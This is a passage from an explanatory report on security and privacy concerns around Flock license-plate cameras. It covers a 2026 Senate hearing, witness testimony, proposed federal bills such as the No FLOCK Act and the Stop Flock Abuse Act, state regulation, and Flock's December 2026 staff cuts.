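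The harm from a stolen password can also depend on how a supplier connects its customers. Verkada, another camera company, told Roll Call that it has no national network and that customers can see only the data in their own systems. If so, a thief with one customer's password could search only that customer's cameras, not those of thousands of other agencies. A city that uses Flock could get some of the same protection by turning off sharing, provided the setting works.

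Senator Hawley expanded his investigation beyond Flock on September 3, when he wrote to the chief executives of Axon, Motorola Solutions and Verkada that he was also investigating how they collect and use data (*Hawley Expands Investigation into Surveillance Cameras, Warns Flock Competitors*). He had already given Flock until September 8 to produce documents, according to his office.

### The Senate hearing of September 23

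The Senate Judiciary Committee's panel on crime and counterterrorism, which Hawley chairs, held a hearing on the cameras on September 23, 2026. Langley and the heads of the three competitors declined to testify, according to Roll Call's *Flock cameras draw bipartisan concerns at Senate hearing* (2026). Nobody from Flock was there to answer questions about the stolen camera, whose files had been public for a week, or the penetration test, which Castaldo had summarized the day before.

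Benn Jordan gave the main testimony on security. He said Flock didn't store its data securely enough, but that the company seemed to be taking the issue more seriously. He asked lawmakers to require "independent security testing and inspections" of private companies that supply surveillance to governments. He also asked for a federal privacy law comparable to the European Union's.

Jordan's testing proposal would address the weaknesses more directly than anything else senators heard that day. If the law required testing, a government agency rather than Flock could choose the testers, set the scope and decide which results to publish. Testers could also inspect cameras already on the street to see whether they had received Flock's fixes.

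Hawley brought up Joshua Michael's device map, which had just become public. The map shows more than 170,000 devices, including planned and retired ones, although Smalley describes them as Flock cameras "in use." The map was still relevant to the hearing because Michael could make it only after Flock left a key exposed.

The other witnesses talked mostly about privacy and policing. Ross Teeple, the sheriff of Pinal County, testified that Flock had told him its images weren't sharp enough to recognize a person. He said he was looking at pictures in which he could recognize someone, and accused the company of "disinformation." If people are recognizable in the images, a hacker who stole them could do more harm.

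Lindsey Isaacs, a Florida driver, described spending 13 days in jail after police wrongly blamed her for a crash that killed three people. A Flock camera had photographed her black Dodge Durango about three miles away, but a witness had described the Durango in the crash as maroon. Smalley writes that the camera's data "was wrong," but Figueroa's account suggests that the camera correctly recorded her car and police drew the wrong conclusion, a mistake that better security would not have prevented.

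Alasdair Whitney of the Institute for Justice asked Congress to promote a model law that would generally require a warrant for searches of past location data. It would also limit how long agencies keep the data and how they share it. The warrant rule would restrain police officers, but it wouldn't stop someone using a stolen password unless the software checked for a warrant before running the search. The retention limit would reduce the amount of data either could search.

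### The No FLOCK Act and other bills

Two members of Congress announced the No FLOCK Act on September 16, the day news of the stolen camera became public. Constantin reports that the bill would use federal highway money to push states to restrict plate readers. It is probably the bill by Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi that Roll Call describes, which would require states to ban the readers to receive some transportation funds. States could still allow them for collecting tolls, identifying stolen vehicles and finding missing people. Krishnamoorthi had signed the 2025 letter asking the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Flock's login security.

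The exceptions could leave much of the security problem in place. A camera used to find stolen cars still has to photograph every passing car so the system can check each plate against a list. The risk would fall substantially only if the law also required operators to quickly delete plates that don't match.

A stricter version of the idea failed in May 2026, when the House transportation committee defeated an amendment that would have barred recipients of federal highway money from using plate readers for anything except tolls. Krishnamoorthi's exceptions for stolen vehicles and missing people might win over some members who opposed that amendment. Neither chamber appears to have voted on the No FLOCK Act by early December.

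Members of Congress from both parties proposed other restrictions. The table uses Roll Call's and Smalley's summaries and adds details of the Flock-Off Act from Police1's *Bipartisan 'Flock-Off Act' would block federal funding for ALPR systems*.

| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Flock Abuse Act | Hawley | Require encryption, supervisor audits and written approval for searches, and limit retention to 10 days |
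| Ban Flock Act | Sanders, Merkley, Ocasio-Cortez | Bar federal use, deny federal funding to states that use the cameras, and let people sue the federal government |
| Flock-Off Act | Massie, Burlison | Bar federal funding and require the removal or shutdown of federally funded cameras within 180 days, except for tolls and border security |
| Burchett's bill | Burchett | Bar federal agencies from buying or running systems that track people by plate, face or other biometric data |
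| Self's bill | Self | Restrict federal funding and require a warrant for federal use of state or local data, except in emergencies |

Hawley's bill is the only one in the table that directly addresses how companies protect the data, but its encryption rule might not have protected the stolen camera's recordings, which were encrypted but stored with their key. A stronger rule would require companies to keep the key where a thief can't read it and to have an independent party check that they do.

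The bill's 10-day limit would make more difference in towns that still keep data for 30 days, since an intruder would find a third as much. It is slightly looser than the seven-day default Flock adopted for new customers in August. The bill would also exempt driver data from public records requests, which could stop police from accidentally releasing people's plate numbers. But if the exemption covers search logs, it could also block the main way stalking victims have discovered that an officer was tracking them.

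Chad Marlow of the ACLU, who also testified at the hearing, told Smalley that only a ban would keep people safe from plate readers. A ban would remove the cameras' security risk, but police could no longer use them in investigations. The funding bills would probably have less effect in towns that pay for the cameras themselves.

By November 10 Congress had at least nine bills on plate readers, according to Focal News' *Bipartisan Push in Congress to Rein in License Plate Cameras* (2026). The outlet also reported that a federal judge had found in October that the technology was a dragnet surveillance system. That ruling concerns how much the cameras collect rather than how secure they are. Smalley wrote in October that it was unclear whether congressional leaders would make time for votes before year's end.

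### What states did

States moved faster than Congress, but they also focused on how police use the data. Connecticut passed rules in 2026 that limit how long agencies can keep the data and forbid them from giving it to immigration authorities. Governor Ned Lamont later called for a pause on new Flock cameras and said the state would tighten those rules, according to News 12. He wants the council that sets police training standards to write more thorough guidelines, which could include security requirements for cameras and logins.

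Kentucky also adopted new regulations on plate readers in 2026. At a committee hearing around the start of September, members of both parties told a Flock executive they wanted further regulation (WVXU, *Amid backlash, Kentucky lawmakers signal support for more Flock camera regulations*, 2026). In Ohio, two Democratic state representatives asked the transportation department to stop issuing permits for Flock cameras along state highways and to disclose how many it had approved (WKYC, *Ohio lawmakers call for pause on Flock license plate reader cameras*, 2026).

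Officials can't inspect cameras they don't know about. St. Lucie County, Florida, discovered 14 Flock cameras that it had issued no permits for, Smalley writes, citing the *Washington Post*. A public register of permits would help local governments find unpermitted cameras and check that Flock has updated them. It would also reveal some of the camera locations that Flock tried to have taken offline in September.

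### Flock in December 2026

Flock continued to present its technology as valuable to police and its problems as fixable. It told Axios that the privacy and security changes it announced in August followed a year of listening to customers, communities and civil liberties groups. But it hadn't sent anyone to the Senate hearing, and it didn't respond when Smalley asked about the bills and its dispute with Michael.

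Flock cut 28% of its staff on December 2, 2026. The effect on security depends largely on whether those cut included engineers who write and install fixes, or members of the new team that handles reports of flaws. A police department deciding whether to renew its contract could reasonably ask how many people still do each job.
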